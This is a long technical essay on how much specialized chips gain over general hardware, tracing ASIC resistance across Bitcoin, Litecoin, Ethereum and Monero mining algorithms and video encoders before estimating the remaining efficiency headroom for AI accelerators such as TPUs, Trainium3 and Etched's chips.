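Anyone who controls most of a mining network's hashing power can carry out a 51% attack, rewriting recent payments to spend the same coins twice. Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019) explains why ASICs raise this risk. Once ASICs far outperform CPUs, CPU owners have no reason to keep mining, and a few companies end up with most of the hashing power, as happened in Bitcoin.

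*EIP-1057*, a proposal for a new Ethereum mining algorithm, defines ASIC resistance as the efficiency gap between specialized hardware and the hardware that many people already own. No algorithm can close the gap, because anything that runs on a GPU also runs on a copy of that GPU with the unused parts removed. A coin's developers can only try to design an algorithm that leaves few parts unused.

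Ethereum's technical specification, which the proposal quotes, describes two ways to make a mining algorithm resist specialized chips. The algorithm can need so much memory that a chip can't work on many attempts at once, or it can require such general computation that the best chip for it is an ordinary processor. Litecoin and Ethereum relied on memory. Monero tried memory first and then switched to general computation.

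### Litecoin's scratchpad was too small

Litecoin launched in 2011 with scrypt, a function that Colin Percival had designed for turning passwords into encryption keys. Scrypt fills a block of memory, called the scratchpad, with random-looking data and reads it back in an unpredictable order. Litecoin's scratchpad is 128 kilobytes, more than a thousand times the 96 bytes a SHA-256 circuit has to hold, but it still fits on a chip next to the arithmetic circuits. According to Marscoin Foundation's *Scrypt vs RandomX* (2026), Percival had warned that the setting was too low, and the first scrypt ASICs shipped by March 2014.

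Litecoin's developers had a reason to keep the scratchpad small, since every computer in the network has to check each new block, and with scrypt a check takes as much memory as a mining attempt. *Equihash*, a paper proposing a different algorithm, points out that slow checks would hurt the network's connections and let an attacker tie up other computers with false blocks.

Scrypt's memory requirement reduced the ASIC's advantage, but not nearly enough to keep ASICs out. In the 28 nm models by Xie and colleagues, the ASIC's energy advantage over the same graphics card was about 820 times for Bitcoin and 155 times for Litecoin, which uses scrypt. The advantage for Litecoin was therefore about a fifth as large.

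Other estimates for scrypt differ. EIP-1057 puts scrypt's potential ASIC gain at about 1,000 times, the same as for SHA-256, because the scratchpad fits easily on the chip. That seems to ignore the silicon the scratchpads take up. *Equihash* puts scrypt's efficiency gain over CPUs at 100 times, while Xie and colleagues' model gives 685 times.

Mining with the Equihash algorithm takes a lot of memory, but checking the result takes little, which removes Litecoin's dilemma. Zcash adopted Equihash in 2016, and ASICs for mining it existed by 2018. EIP-1057 estimates that an ASIC could achieve a gain of about 100 times. The roughly 150 megabytes of data could still fit on a large chip, where dedicated circuits would sort and compare them quickly.

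Some coins tried to resist ASICs by combining several hash functions instead of relying on memory. X11 runs eleven different hash functions in a row, and X16R changes the order of its functions. Neither did much against ASICs, since a designer can build one circuit for each function and add a small programmable controller that sets the order. One such machine, the Baikal BK-X, received upgrades for new orderings after it went on sale. EIP-1057 also puts the potential gain from ASICs at 1,000 times for these algorithms.

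### Ethereum made ASICs buy the same memory as GPUs

Ethereum's algorithm, Ethash, uses a table of more than a gigabyte, which is too large for any chip to hold. Computing one hash requires reading 128 bytes from the table 64 times, at places that depend on the previous results. That is about 8 kilobytes of memory traffic per hash, whereas a Bitcoin chip needs a few dozen bytes for billions of hashes. A graphics card that can read 256 gigabytes a second from memory therefore can't compute more than 31 million Ethash hashes a second, however fast its arithmetic is.

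ASICs face the same limit. According to 2Miners, Bitmain announced the Antminer E3 in April 2018, which computed 180 million hashes a second. By the same arithmetic, it needed almost 1.5 terabytes of memory traffic a second, as much as six of those cards would need. Memory chips are already specialized, mass-produced parts, and GPU makers can buy them as easily as ASIC makers can.

An Ethash ASIC can still leave out most of the rest of a GPU. EIP-1057 puts the potential gain at about 2 times. Cryptonewz's *Ethereums ProgPoW proposal an expensive game of whack a mole* (2019) gives a range of 2 to 4 times for Ethash ASICs over GPUs, and reports Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's figure of 2.5 times for the E3. Buterin's figure is for purchase price per hash and the other two are estimates, so the gain in energy efficiency is uncertain, but it is clearly far below the hundreds of times that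 Bitcoin and Litecoin ASICs gained.

Even a twofold gain in efficiency was enough to sell machines. The difficulty adjusts until the least efficient miners barely cover their electricity costs, so a miner who uses half as much electricity for the same work makes a good profit. EIP-1057 says that ASICs may have supplied as much as 40% of Ethereum's hashing power.

EIP-1057 therefore proposed to replace Ethash with ProgPoW, which adds random arithmetic to the memory reads. The sequence of operations changes every ten blocks, or about two minutes. EIP-1057 explains that changing it only every five days would give some miners time to write hand-optimized versions. ProgPoW also doubles the size of each memory read and adds reads from the GPU's cache, so that the algorithm uses nearly every part of the chip. EIP-1057 estimates that an ASIC could gain 1.1 to 1.2 times by dropping the graphics circuits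 and floating-point arithmetic. That estimate comes from ProgPoW's own designers, and nobody built an ASIC that would test it. Cryptonewz objected that ProgPoW would widen the gap between GPU models, which would benefit people with newer and more expensive cards.

Ethereum never adopted ProgPoW. In September 2022 it replaced mining with proof of stake, in which people who lock up coins as a deposit take turns adding blocks. Its developers had planned this for years, so anyone who bought an Ethash ASIC was betting on when it would happen. Ethash ASICs and mining GPUs lost their main use on the same day. But GPU owners could sell their cards to gamers or rent them out for other work, while an Ethash ASIC could only mine smaller coins with the same or a very similar algorithm. Cryptonewz had pointed out that difference three years earlier.

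### Monero changed the algorithm every six months

Monero's first algorithm, CryptoNight, needs a 2-megabyte scratchpad for each attempt, 16 times the size of Litecoin's. EIP-1057 estimates that an ASIC could achieve a gain of about 50 times. Such a chip would be almost all memory, which would limit how many attempts it could run at once.

Bitmain announced an ASIC anyway in March 2018, the Antminer X3, which computed 220,000 CryptoNight hashes a second while drawing 455 watts. According to CriptoNoticias, that was ten times the speed of competing machines.

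Monero's developers responded by changing CryptoNight slightly. A program is easy to update for a small change, but the X3's circuits were fixed, and according to reaster.dev, the emergency changes made the machines useless for mining Monero. More changes followed about every six months until late 2019.

Each change worked only for a while. In a meeting log published by Monero (2019), one developer recalled that a single party had gained most of the hashing power before the team had set a date for the previous change. "Imo we were just praying at that point they wouldn't do anything malicious", the developer wrote. Someone had evidently found it worthwhile to design a chip that would earn money for only a few months.

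Frequent changes also caused problems for Monero. Everyone who ran its software had to update twice a year, and a few developers decided what to change. In the same meeting, one participant argued that a longer-lasting algorithm would make Monero less centralized by reducing its reliance on those developers. Another doubted that RandomX, the replacement they were discussing, would remove the advantage that economies of scale give large miners.

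### RandomX turns the algorithm into a stream of programs

Monero adopted RandomX in November 2019. Its developers assumed that somebody would build a chip for any fixed calculation, so they designed a task for which the best chip would be a CPU. Each attempt works roughly like this:

1. Use the block header and nonce to generate a random program of 256 instructions, including integer and floating-point arithmetic, memory reads and branches.
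2. Fill a 2-megabyte scratchpad, sized to fit in a CPU's cache.
3. Run the program many times over, reading from the scratchpad and from a 2-gigabyte dataset, and use the result to generate the next program.
4. Hash the final contents of the scratchpad and registers.

One RandomX hash takes about 4.2 million instructions, compared with a few thousand simple operations for a Bitcoin hash. The RandomX design document lists the parts of a CPU that the programs should keep busy: several levels of cache, the integer and floating-point units, the memory controller, and the circuits that run several instructions at once. People who only want to check a block can use 256 megabytes of memory instead of 2 gigabytes, but it's slower.

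A chip can't have a fixed pipeline for a program that nobody has seen before. It has to fetch and decode instructions like any CPU, so it loses most of the efficiency of fixed-function hardware.

Bitmain has nonetheless sold two machines for RandomX. The Antminer X5, from 2023, computes 212,000 hashes a second on 1,350 watts. Riccardo Spagni, a former lead developer of Monero, told CriptoNoticias that it was a board of small CPUs using the open RISC-V instruction set, and so not really an ASIC. The Antminer X9 went on sale in December 2025, and Bitmain planned to ship it from July 2026. Bitmain lists it at 1 million hashes a second on 2,472 watts. ASIC Miner Value's *Bitmain Antminer X9 (1Mh/s)* lists the same specifications but an August 2026 release date.

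The X9's advantage depends heavily on which CPU it is compared with. In early 2026, the Monero developer SChernykh listed results for many CPUs in *RandomX v2 testing*, including some results from other testers. The last column of this table shows the X9's hashes per joule divided by each machine's.

| Hardware | Watts | Hashes per joule | X9's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Ryzen 9 9950X, desktop, full power | 285 | 95 | 4.2× |
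| Antminer X5 | 1,350 | 157 | 2.6× |
| AMD Ryzen 9 9950X, limited to 100 watts | 100 | 199 | 2.0× |
| AMD Ryzen AI 9 365, laptop | 28 | 276 | 1.5× |
| AMD Ryzen 9 7945HX, laptop | 62 | 318 | 1.3× |
| Antminer X9 | 2,472 | 405 | 1× |

The X5 does less work per joule than three of these four CPU settings. However, the CPU figures cover only the processor, while the Antminer figures presumably cover the whole machine. If memory, power supply and other parts added 50 watts to each computer, the X9 would do 2.3 times as much work per joule as the 7945HX and 5 times as much as the 9950X at full power.

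The X9 is also cheaper per hash. It costs $5,600, or $5.60 for each thousand hashes a second. Marscoin Foundation says that a $300 Ryzen 7 reaches 15,000 to 18,000 hashes a second, which works out at $17 to $20 per thousand for the processor alone. That speed looks optimistic, since SChernykh's list gives 8,624 for the eight-core Ryzen 7 3700X. So the X9's advantage in purchase price is probably more than threefold. (The same article says that no RandomX ASIC exists, although the X5 had been on sale for more than two years. The claim holds only for a reader who agrees with Spagni that the X5 is a board of CPUs.)

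Monero's developers responded with a second version of RandomX. CoinPro's *Monero Under Pressure* dates the release to March 25, 2026. The new programs have 384 instructions instead of 256 and twice as many steps of the AES cipher, for which CPUs have built-in circuits. A CPU can do most of the added AES work while it waits for data from memory, so the extra steps slow it down only slightly. On the processors that SChernykh lists, version 2 does 53% more work per hash, but the change in hashes per joule ranged from −24% to +8%.

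If the X9 gained nothing from this and had 53% more work to do, it would fall to about 265 hashes per joule and lose its advantage over the best laptop chip, the 7945HX, which SChernykh lists at 271 on version 2. But the X9 may also have waiting time to fill, particularly if it too is a board of small CPUs. Hugo Quinteiro, whom CoinPro quotes as a crypto expert, expects Bitmain to respond with new optimizations and Monero to keep having to revise the algorithm.

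### The advantage shrinks with memory traffic and variety

| Algorithm (coin) | What it demands | First ASICs | ASIC advantage | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 (Bitcoin) | Fixed steps, 96 bytes | 2013 | 820× over a GPU, in energy | Model at the same node |
| scrypt (Litecoin) | Fixed steps, 128 KB | 2014 | 155× over a GPU, in energy | Model at the same node |
| Equihash (Zcash) | Sorting, about 150 MB | 2018 | about 100× | Estimate in EIP-1057 |
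| CryptoNight (Monero to 2019) | Fixed steps, 2 MB | 2018 | about 50× | Estimate in EIP-1057 |
| Ethash (Ethereum to 2022) | 8 KB of reads per hash from over 1 GB | 2018 | 2–4× over a GPU | Estimates |
| RandomX (Monero) | Random programs, 2 MB and 2 GB | 2023 | 1.3–5× over a recent CPU, in energy | Maker's figures against measured CPUs |
| ProgPoW (proposed for Ethereum) | Random programs and the memory reads of Ethash, doubled | none | 1.1–1.2× over a GPU | Estimate by its advocates |

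The figures differ in quality and baseline, so only the large differences between them are meaningful. The gain from ASICs was hundreds of times for a fixed calculation that used almost no data, but less than ten times when each attempt depended on memory outside the chip or on a program that changed every time.

The amount of memory an algorithm needs matters less than whether that memory fits on the chip. Equihash needs about 75 times as much as CryptoNight, yet its estimated advantage from specialized hardware is larger. A designer can put Equihash's 150 megabytes of memory next to the sorting circuits, but an Ethash ASIC has to fetch its data from outside the chip, as a GPU does.

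How long a coin stayed free of ASICs also had little to do with its algorithm's resistance to them. The first ASICs for Ethash, which had an advantage of 2 to 4 times, appeared about three years after Ethereum's launch. Scrypt ASICs took about as long to appear, though their advantage was 155 times. Chip makers seem to have waited until a coin was valuable enough, then accepted whatever advantage they could get.

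### A new video format joins the old ones

When a coin changes its mining algorithm, chips built for the old one stop earning money that day. Video encoding chips become obsolete more slowly, partly because a video standard specifies how to decode video but leaves the encoding method open.

The H.264 standard defines a decoder's output exactly, so a fixed-function decoder from 2007 can still play a standard H.264 file made today. It doesn't specify how an encoder should search for matching blocks, which descriptions it should try or how it should distribute bits between frames. An encoder can use any method that produces a file the decoder can read. For example, Ranganathan and colleagues explain that the specification completely defines how to decode entropy-coded data but leaves many options for encoding it.

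An outdated encoder chip therefore still makes files that play. They are just larger than those from a newer encoder.

Hardware for a new video format arrives after a delay. The years in this table are approximate and refer to PC graphics circuits. Phones and televisions sometimes got decoders earlier.

| Format | Published | Hardware decoding in PCs | Hardware encoding in PCs |
|---|---|---|---|
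| H.264 | 2003 | 2006–2007 | 2011 |
| VP9 | 2013 | 2015–2016 | 2016 |
| AV1 | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 |

Hardware decoders took two to four years to appear, and hardware encoders took three to eight. The developers of AV2, the successor to AV1, planned to publish it at the end of 2025. If its hardware takes as long as AV1's did, PCs will have hardware decoders for it from about 2028 and encoders from about 2030.

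Data centres had similar delays. Google began rolling out its second VCU, which could encode AV1, three years after that format was published. Meta's 2023 chip could encode nothing newer than VP9, which was then ten years old.

The old formats survive because viewers keep their devices for years. Laptops can play a new format in software once someone writes a decoder, but phones and televisions rely on fixed-function decoders to save power, so they can't play it until their owners replace them. A video service has to keep producing H.264 for these devices alongside each new format. A chip that encodes H.264 therefore stays useful long after VP9 and AV1 appear, although the share of viewing it serves slowly declines.

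### What Google left in software

Google's engineers designed the VCU for a service that would keep changing. Ranganathan and colleagues describe their rule as "ossifying only the computationally expensive infrequently-changing aspects of the system". Hardwiring a part that needs little computation would save little, and hardwiring one that still changes could make the chip obsolete.

| Part of the job | Where it runs | Google's reason |
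|---|---|---|
| Encoding each frame: motion search, choice of block sizes, entropy coding, filtering | Fixed circuits | The largest cost, and stable enough |
| Decoding | Fixed circuits | The next largest cost, and very stable |
| Rate control: bits per frame and types of frame | Server's CPU | Keeps changing |
| Assigning work to chips and machines | Software | Keeps changing |
| Rarely used features | Server's CPU | Too little work to justify circuits |

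Software controls the chip with only four commands: run a job on a core, copy data in, copy data out, and wait for a job to finish. The program on the server sets the order of decoding, scaling and encoding frames, so it can switch between a quick encoding for a live broadcast and a slow two-pass encoding for an upload without any change to the chip. The encoder cores keep no information from one frame to the next, so any free core can take the next job from any video.

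Google also made the control software easy to replace by running it as an ordinary program. Updating it interrupts only that program, whereas updating the chip's built-in software means taking machines out of service. This allowed Google to steadily improve rate control after the launch.

The same flexibility let Google fix an imbalance between the decoder and encoder cores. In real use, the decoder cores were about 98% busy, which sometimes left the encoder cores waiting for video. After six months, the team moved some of the decoding to the servers' CPUs, and the load on the decoder cores fell to about 91%. Separately, the team gave more weight to which of a server's two CPUs held the data when assigning jobs, which made processing 16% to 25% faster.

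Google also found new uses for the chip. A single VCU could encode a live stream in VP9 at several resolutions, with a delay of about five seconds between the camera and the viewer. In software, Google had to encode five or six short pieces of the stream at once to keep up. The VCU also encoded games for Stadia, Google's game-streaming service. Google closed Stadia in January 2023, but the chips could still encode other video because they had nothing specific to Stadia built in.

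Google also made the parts that had to be fixed in hardware easier to redesign. The engineers described the encoder in C++, an ordinary programming language, and used a tool to translate it into circuits. This took a fifth to a tenth as much code as the usual hardware language, and they could still add features late in the project. They expected the C++ description to make it easy to move the design to a newer manufacturing process. They accepted that the chip might use somewhat more silicon than a hand-made design.

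A mining chip has no such division, because the part that never changes is the entire job.

### The machines stay behind when the miners leave

Mining chips can lose their value even when the algorithm stays the same. By July 2026 Bitcoin's difficulty had fallen by about a fifth from its peak the previous November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026). Only two falls had been deeper since ASICs took over, one after China banned mining in 2021 and the other after the price slump of 2018. This time no government had intervened, but the price of bitcoin had dropped by 47% in a year, to about $63,100, and the reward for each block had halved in April 2024.

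Miners with older machines switched off first. Machines of the Antminer S19 generation could cover their electricity bills only where power cost less than about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the newer S21 still made a profit. The S19 computes the same hashes as the S21 but uses more energy for each. In March 2026 the investment firm CoinShares had estimated that 15% to 20% of the world's mining machines were running at a loss.

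Many mining companies turned to AI. ChinaTechNews reports that Hut 8, Core Scientific and TeraWulf signed AI data centre agreements worth billions of dollars each, and that Hut 8's contracts totalled $26.6 billion. A group of mining shares rose by 56% in early 2026 while bitcoin fell by 17%, because investors had begun to value the companies for their access to electricity.

The companies could use their land, grid connections and experience with machines that use a lot of power for AI, but not their chips. MiningBoard's *Bitmain Antminer X9 (1M)* explains that an ASIC runs a single hash function and that only general-purpose GPUs can be rented out for AI. A Bitcoin chip contains hundreds of copies of the SHA-256 circuit. It has no multipliers for a neural network's arithmetic, no memory for the weights and no way to load a program.

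Miners who had bought GPUs were in a better position. CoreWeave, now a large provider of AI computing, started by mining Ethereum on GPUs in 2017 and was already renting GPUs out for other work when Ethereum ended mining. An S19 owner can only look for cheaper electricity, sell the machine to someone with cheaper electricity, or switch it off.

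## How much of this gain is still open to AI accelerators?

The GPUs that companies buy for AI are already partly specialized. Since 2017, Nvidia's have had circuits that multiply two small matrices with a single instruction. The graphics cards that mining ASICs replaced had nothing comparable for SHA-256, so AI ASICs have to improve on a much stronger baseline. One way to estimate the remaining gain is to work out how much energy a modern GPU uses for anything other than arithmetic.

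### The overhead that is left

Suppose a share *f* of a chip's energy goes to overhead, such as fetching and decoding instructions, and the rest to useful arithmetic. A chip that did the same arithmetic with no overhead would use only 1 − *f* times as much energy. The most it could gain in work per joule is therefore:

gain = 1 / (1 − *f*)

If 90% of the energy is overhead, removing it can improve efficiency by at most 10 times. Lecture slides from MIT (2023) show that only 6% of a small embedded processor's energy goes to arithmetic, which puts the limit at about 17 times. For a CPU that reorders its instructions, Dally and colleagues put the overhead above 99.9%, so the limit is over 1,000 times. But if only 20% is overhead, the limit is 1.25 times.

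Nvidia has cut the overhead per operation by making each instruction do more arithmetic. Dally (2023) estimates in *Hardware for Deep Learning* that a GPU uses about 30 pJ to fetch and decode an instruction and collect the numbers it works on, however much arithmetic the instruction does. The table applies that figure to successive Nvidia instructions, with all energies scaled to a 45 nm process.

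| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic | Overhead as a share of the total | Most that removing it could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition, 16-bit | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 95% | 21× |
| Four multiplications and additions, 16-bit | 8 | 6 pJ | 83% | 6× |
| Matrix instruction, 16-bit (Volta GPUs) | 128 | 110 pJ | 21% | 1.27× |
| Matrix instruction, 8-bit (Turing GPUs) | 1,024 | 160 pJ | 16% | 1.19× |
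| GPUs on sale in 2026 | – | – | about 11% | 1.12× |

Dally's slides list the first four overheads as 2,000%, 500%, 22% and 16%. The first two are percentages of the arithmetic, while the last two roughly match the overhead's share of the total, so the table recalculates all four as shares. The 11% figure comes from a lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (Dally, 2026). Whether 11% is a share of the total or a percentage of the arithmetic, it limits the remaining gain to about 1.1 times.

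In their 2020 article, Dally and colleagues reached similar results for the two matrix instructions. They concluded that a dedicated chip such as Google's TPU could save at most 23% of the energy used in 16-bit matrix multiplication and 13% in 8-bit, which is equivalent to doing at most 1.30 and 1.15 times as much work per joule.

These are estimates by Nvidia's chief scientist, and the older ones are sums of typical energies for each kind of operation, not measurements of a finished GPU. They don't need to be exact, because even if overhead took 40% of a GPU's energy, removing it would improve energy efficiency only 1.7 times.

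### What the formula leaves out

The formula is accurate only if the useful arithmetic takes the same energy on both chips, which is often not the case. The Stanford video encoder with wide instructions still spent about 90% of its energy on overhead, so by the formula it should have used at most about 10 times as much energy as the ASIC. It used 50 times as much, because the ASIC also moved less data and had smaller arithmetic circuits.

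If the custom chip cuts the energy of the useful part by a factor *r*, the limit becomes *r* / (1 − *f*). For the encoder, *r* was about 5. To do ten times as much work per joule as a GPU with 11% overhead, an AI chip would need an *r* of about 9.

One way to raise *r* is to calculate with shorter numbers. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so the energy it uses grows roughly with the square of their length. According to Dally, multiplying two 32-bit integers at 45 nm takes 3.1 pJ, while multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2 pJ. The video encoding ASIC gained a lot from using shorter numbers.

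GPU makers have already made this change for neural networks. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) breaks down the roughly 5,000-fold rise in the peak speed of Nvidia's GPUs over 12 years. Shortening numbers from 32 bits to 4 gave a factor of 32, larger instructions 12.5, better transistors 3, skipping half of the weights 2, and putting two chips in one package another 2.

Excluding the contributions of the transistors and the second chip, design accounts for about an 800-fold gain, whereas Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that design contributed a factor of 1.7 in speed per area among mining ASICs. The 800-fold figure is inflated because a 4-bit operation does less work than a 32-bit one. Still, GPUs already have a large part of the gain from specialized AI hardware, so an ASIC maker can't get that part again.

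Going below 4 bits will be harder, because even 4-bit numbers need extra techniques to be accurate enough. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which brings the true length to 4.5 bits per number. Nvidia also cuts off rare extreme values so that the 16 available steps cover the common ones more finely. Dally said in the 2026 lecture that this makes four bits almost as good as six. Another idea is to store the logarithm of each number, which turns multiplication into addition. With 4 bits, the worst rounding error would be 9% instead of 13%, but Dally thinks few designers have adopted this because ordinary floating-point numbers are close enough. An ASIC maker could adopt a better format first, but Nvidia could add it to its next GPU.

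### Lower voltage

Low voltage made mining chips about four times as energy-efficient, and it improves the efficiency of AI chips too. Nvidia's researchers built a tiny test chip for transformers on TSMC's 5 nm process. It performs 95.6 trillion operations per joule at 0.46 volts, using 4-bit numbers, half of them zeros. Dally lists Nvidia's H100, a GPU of the same manufacturing generation, at 9 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. Dividing the H100's peak speed by its 700 watts gives 5.7 trillion. The test chip is therefore 11 to 17 times as efficient as the H100.

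Shorter numbers and lower voltage, rather than specialization, could explain nearly all of that gain. Halving the length of the numbers cuts the energy a multiplication uses to about a quarter, and halving the voltage does the same for any circuit. The test chip also lacks the GPU's external memory and networking.

Chips run slower at lower voltage. The test chip's clock falls from 1,760 MHz at the highest voltage to 152 MHz at the lowest, so a designer would need almost 12 times as much silicon to do the same work in the same time. An AI company can add multipliers, much as mining companies add hashing circuits, but the multipliers still have to wait for data from memory.

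### Mining is limited by arithmetic, text generation by memory

Arithmetic may already use less than half of the energy in a custom AI chip. An accelerator built by Nvidia's researchers uses 47% of its energy for arithmetic and the rest for moving data around the chip, mostly in and out of small memories. Another accelerator, called EIE, uses 60% of its power for memory. Eliminating all data movement in the Nvidia chip would improve its energy efficiency by a factor of only about 2.1 (1 / 0.47).

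Those figures seem to cover only the chip itself, but a large language model doesn't fit on one. Its weights are in external memory, and how often the chip has to read them depends on what the model is doing.

When a user sends a prompt, the model processes all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in it together. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for thousands of tokens, so the speed of its arithmetic is the limit. This phase, called prefill, is the part of running a language model that most resembles Bitcoin mining.

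The model then generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. In this phase, called decoding, a chip serving a single user has to read, for each new token, every weight the model uses, and it uses each weight for just one multiplication. For a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, that means reading 70 billion bytes per token, whereas a Bitcoin chip needs only a few dozen bytes of input for billions of hashes.

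Nvidia's Blackwell B200 can read 8 trillion bytes a second from memory, so it could generate at most about 114 tokens a second for that user. The arithmetic for those tokens would use less than 1% of the GPU's peak arithmetic speed, so faster multipliers wouldn't raise that limit.

AI companies get around this by serving many users at once. The chip reads a weight and uses it for every request in the batch before reading the next. The table shows roughly how this changes the energy per multiplication and addition. It uses Dally's figures for the 8-bit matrix instruction (0.31 pJ of arithmetic and 0.06 pJ of overhead) and for reading external memory (640 pJ per 32-bit word, or 160 pJ per 8-bit weight).

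| Tokens that share each weight read | Memory energy per multiplication | Gain from removing the overhead | Gain from also making the arithmetic free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 pJ | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| 64 | 2.5 pJ | 1.02× | 1.15× |
| 512 | 0.31 pJ | 1.09× | 2.2× |
| 8,192 (typical of prefill) | 0.02 pJ | 1.18× | 20× |

The memory figure is for the low-power memory used in phones. The stacked memory in AI GPUs takes less energy per bit, so arithmetic starts to matter at smaller batches than in the table. But the calculation ignores data movement within the chip, so no real chip could approach the 20-fold gain in the last row. It also leaves out the KV cache, the stored results from earlier in each conversation that the model must reread for every token. Each user has a separate KV cache, so larger batches don't reduce that traffic.

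Decoding therefore resembles Ethereum's old mining algorithm, Ethash, more than it resembles Bitcoin's. An Ethash ASIC gained only about 2 to 4 times over a GPU because both needed the same memory traffic. AI chip designers can keep more data on the chip, where Dally estimates that a read takes 5 to 50 pJ per word instead of 640. But in 2020 Dally and colleagues put the most that one chip could hold at several hundred megabytes, so a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would need well over a hundred such chips. (Building the weights into the circuit avoids the reads altogether.)

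### Networking and idle circuits

Large models run on several chips at once, and the chips have to exchange results before the next step can start. This delay matters most when a company wants fast answers for each user. In the 2026 lecture, Dally said that Blackwell systems reach about 250 tokens a second per user and that Nvidia wants 2,500 to 5,000, which will take more memory bandwidth and faster communication. Nvidia's network switches already add up partial results in transit, which halves the traffic. An ASIC maker could build a faster network, but that wouldn't require freezing any part of the model.

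Idle circuits are another source of waste. During decoding, a GPU's memory is constantly busy while most of its multipliers are idle. A designer could build a chip with more memory bandwidth and fewer multipliers, but it would be slow at prefill. Dally points out that every chip, programmable or not, has a fixed ratio of memory bandwidth to multipliers. An operator with enough work could buy a different kind of chip for each phase.

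Removing the GPU circuits that AI never uses is a weaker reason to build ASICs than it once was. According to *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026), these circuits waste chip area more than energy, and Nvidia has already removed many of the graphics units from its data centre GPUs.

### Google's first TPU

Google's first TPU is the best precedent for a large gain over GPUs in AI. Google's engineers reported in 2017 that it was 15 to 30 times as fast as the Intel CPU and Nvidia GPU they compared it with, and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. A later article by the same team, *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*, summarizes the gain in performance per watt as roughly 50 times.

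The GPU was from Nvidia's Kepler generation, designed for graphics and scientific computing. It ran neural networks using 32-bit floating-point numbers and had no matrix instructions, while the TPU used 8-bit integers and one very large matrix unit. Dally estimates that Nvidia's own GPUs gained a factor of about 16 from moving from 32 to 8 bits, and another factor of 12.5 from larger instructions. Together, these two gains are more than enough to account for the TPU's lead.

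Nvidia added 16-bit matrix instructions to its GPUs in 2017 and 8-bit ones in the next generation. The TPU's efficiency gain was over a GPU without such specialized circuits, so a new ASIC can't repeat it against a GPU that has them.

### Programmable AI chips in 2026

Current measurements are consistent with this, though none isolates the effect of specialization. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark, InferenceX, that compares the cost of generating tokens on different chips. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's latest TPU matched or beat Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell system. In a test that replays real sessions with coding agents, Trainium3 did more work per dollar of total cost of ownership than every other chip except Nvidia's newest, Vera Rubin. Chen and colleagues attribute the result partly to Amazon's very low costs and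 partly to the chip's design. For example, Trainium3, unlike Nvidia's GPUs, can use its full memory bandwidth even for small transfers.

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, did better still against Blackwell. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) found in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that it generated more tokens per megawatt than Blackwell in almost all conditions. It produced over 700 tokens a second for a single user of DeepSeek R1 without predicting several tokens at a time, a shortcut that its rivals used. Yet it runs many different models and isn't tied to one architecture, and OpenAI's engineers even got it to run the video game Doom.

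OpenAI supplied the figures, although SemiAnalysis watched some of the tests in the lab. The tests didn't include the agent sessions used for Trainium3. The choice of comparison system matters more, because one new generation of GPUs can erase a lead that looks large. Jalapeño uses the same generation of memory as Vera Rubin, which was already starting to ship to customers while OpenAI had only engineering samples. Shan and colleagues put Vera Rubin at 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the older GB200, so Jalapeño would need a larger lead than that over the GB200 to stay ahead of Vera Rubin.

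Both ASICs suggest that a well-designed AI chip can match or beat a GPU of its generation on cost or energy. Neither comes close to the gain of hundreds of times that a mining ASIC achieved at the same node.

### Chips for one architecture

In 2024, Etched predicted a much larger gain. It claimed in *Etched is Making the Biggest Bet in AI* that its transformer-only chip, Sohu, would be an order of magnitude faster and cheaper than Nvidia's then-upcoming B200 GPU and would generate over 500,000 tokens a second with Llama 70B.

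The case for such a chip is reasonable. If the designer knows the sequence of operations in advance, the chip can leave out most programmable circuits and use the space for multipliers. The extra multipliers let it process more tokens per second for large batches and long prompts.

Etched's figure assumes large batches. At 500,000 tokens a second and 8 bits per weight, reading Llama's 70 billion weights separately for each token would take 35,000 terabytes a second, over 4,000 times the B200's memory bandwidth. The arithmetic also requires about 70,000 trillion operations a second, the peak 8-bit speed of seven B200s.

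Energy is the main obstacle to a tenfold gain. Ten times as many multipliers at the same energy per operation would draw several kilowatts, compared with 700 watts for a whole H100. Removing instruction overhead would save only about a tenth of the energy. The rest of the saving would have to come from numbers with fewer bits, lower voltage or less data movement, none of which requires a fixed architecture.

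Dally made the same objection in the 2026 lecture, saying that hardwiring a particular attention method (the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones) "doesn't buy you anything". The example was DeepSeek's V3 model, which compressed the data used for attention and sent each token through only some of the network's parts. A chip with the older method wired in could not have run it. Etched's later choices also support this objection.

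Etched has since switched to chips that support many architectures, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*. In June 2026, Etched (2026) announced over $1 billion in customer contracts and a working chip made on a refined version of TSMC's 5 nm process. The models it was running included Mamba, which is not a transformer. Etched now describes its systems as designed for "models of all shapes".

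Etched now advertises more general advantages. Deutscher reports that the chip's arithmetic circuits run at less than half the voltage of most AI chips, which Etched says allows several times as much arithmetic in the same space. Halving the voltage would cut the energy used for arithmetic to about a quarter. If arithmetic uses 47% of the chip's energy, as in Nvidia's research accelerator, the whole chip would do about 1.5 times as much work per joule.

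Etched also has its own network between chips. Deutscher, citing the Wall Street Journal, says some exchanges take 700 milliseconds, compared with 4,000 on rival chips. The unit is probably nanoseconds, since a system that generates 250 tokens a second has only 4 milliseconds for each token. In either unit, the network would be nearly six times faster at those exchanges.

Etched has not yet shown publicly how much it gains from all this. As of the start of July, it had released no independent benchmark results, according to eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* (2026). Its first customer, the trading firm Jane Street, installed a rack that month and then led Etched's next funding round. In late November, Chen and colleagues listed the newer chips in their benchmark, and Etched's was not among them.

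## What does freezing a whole AI model into a chip gain?

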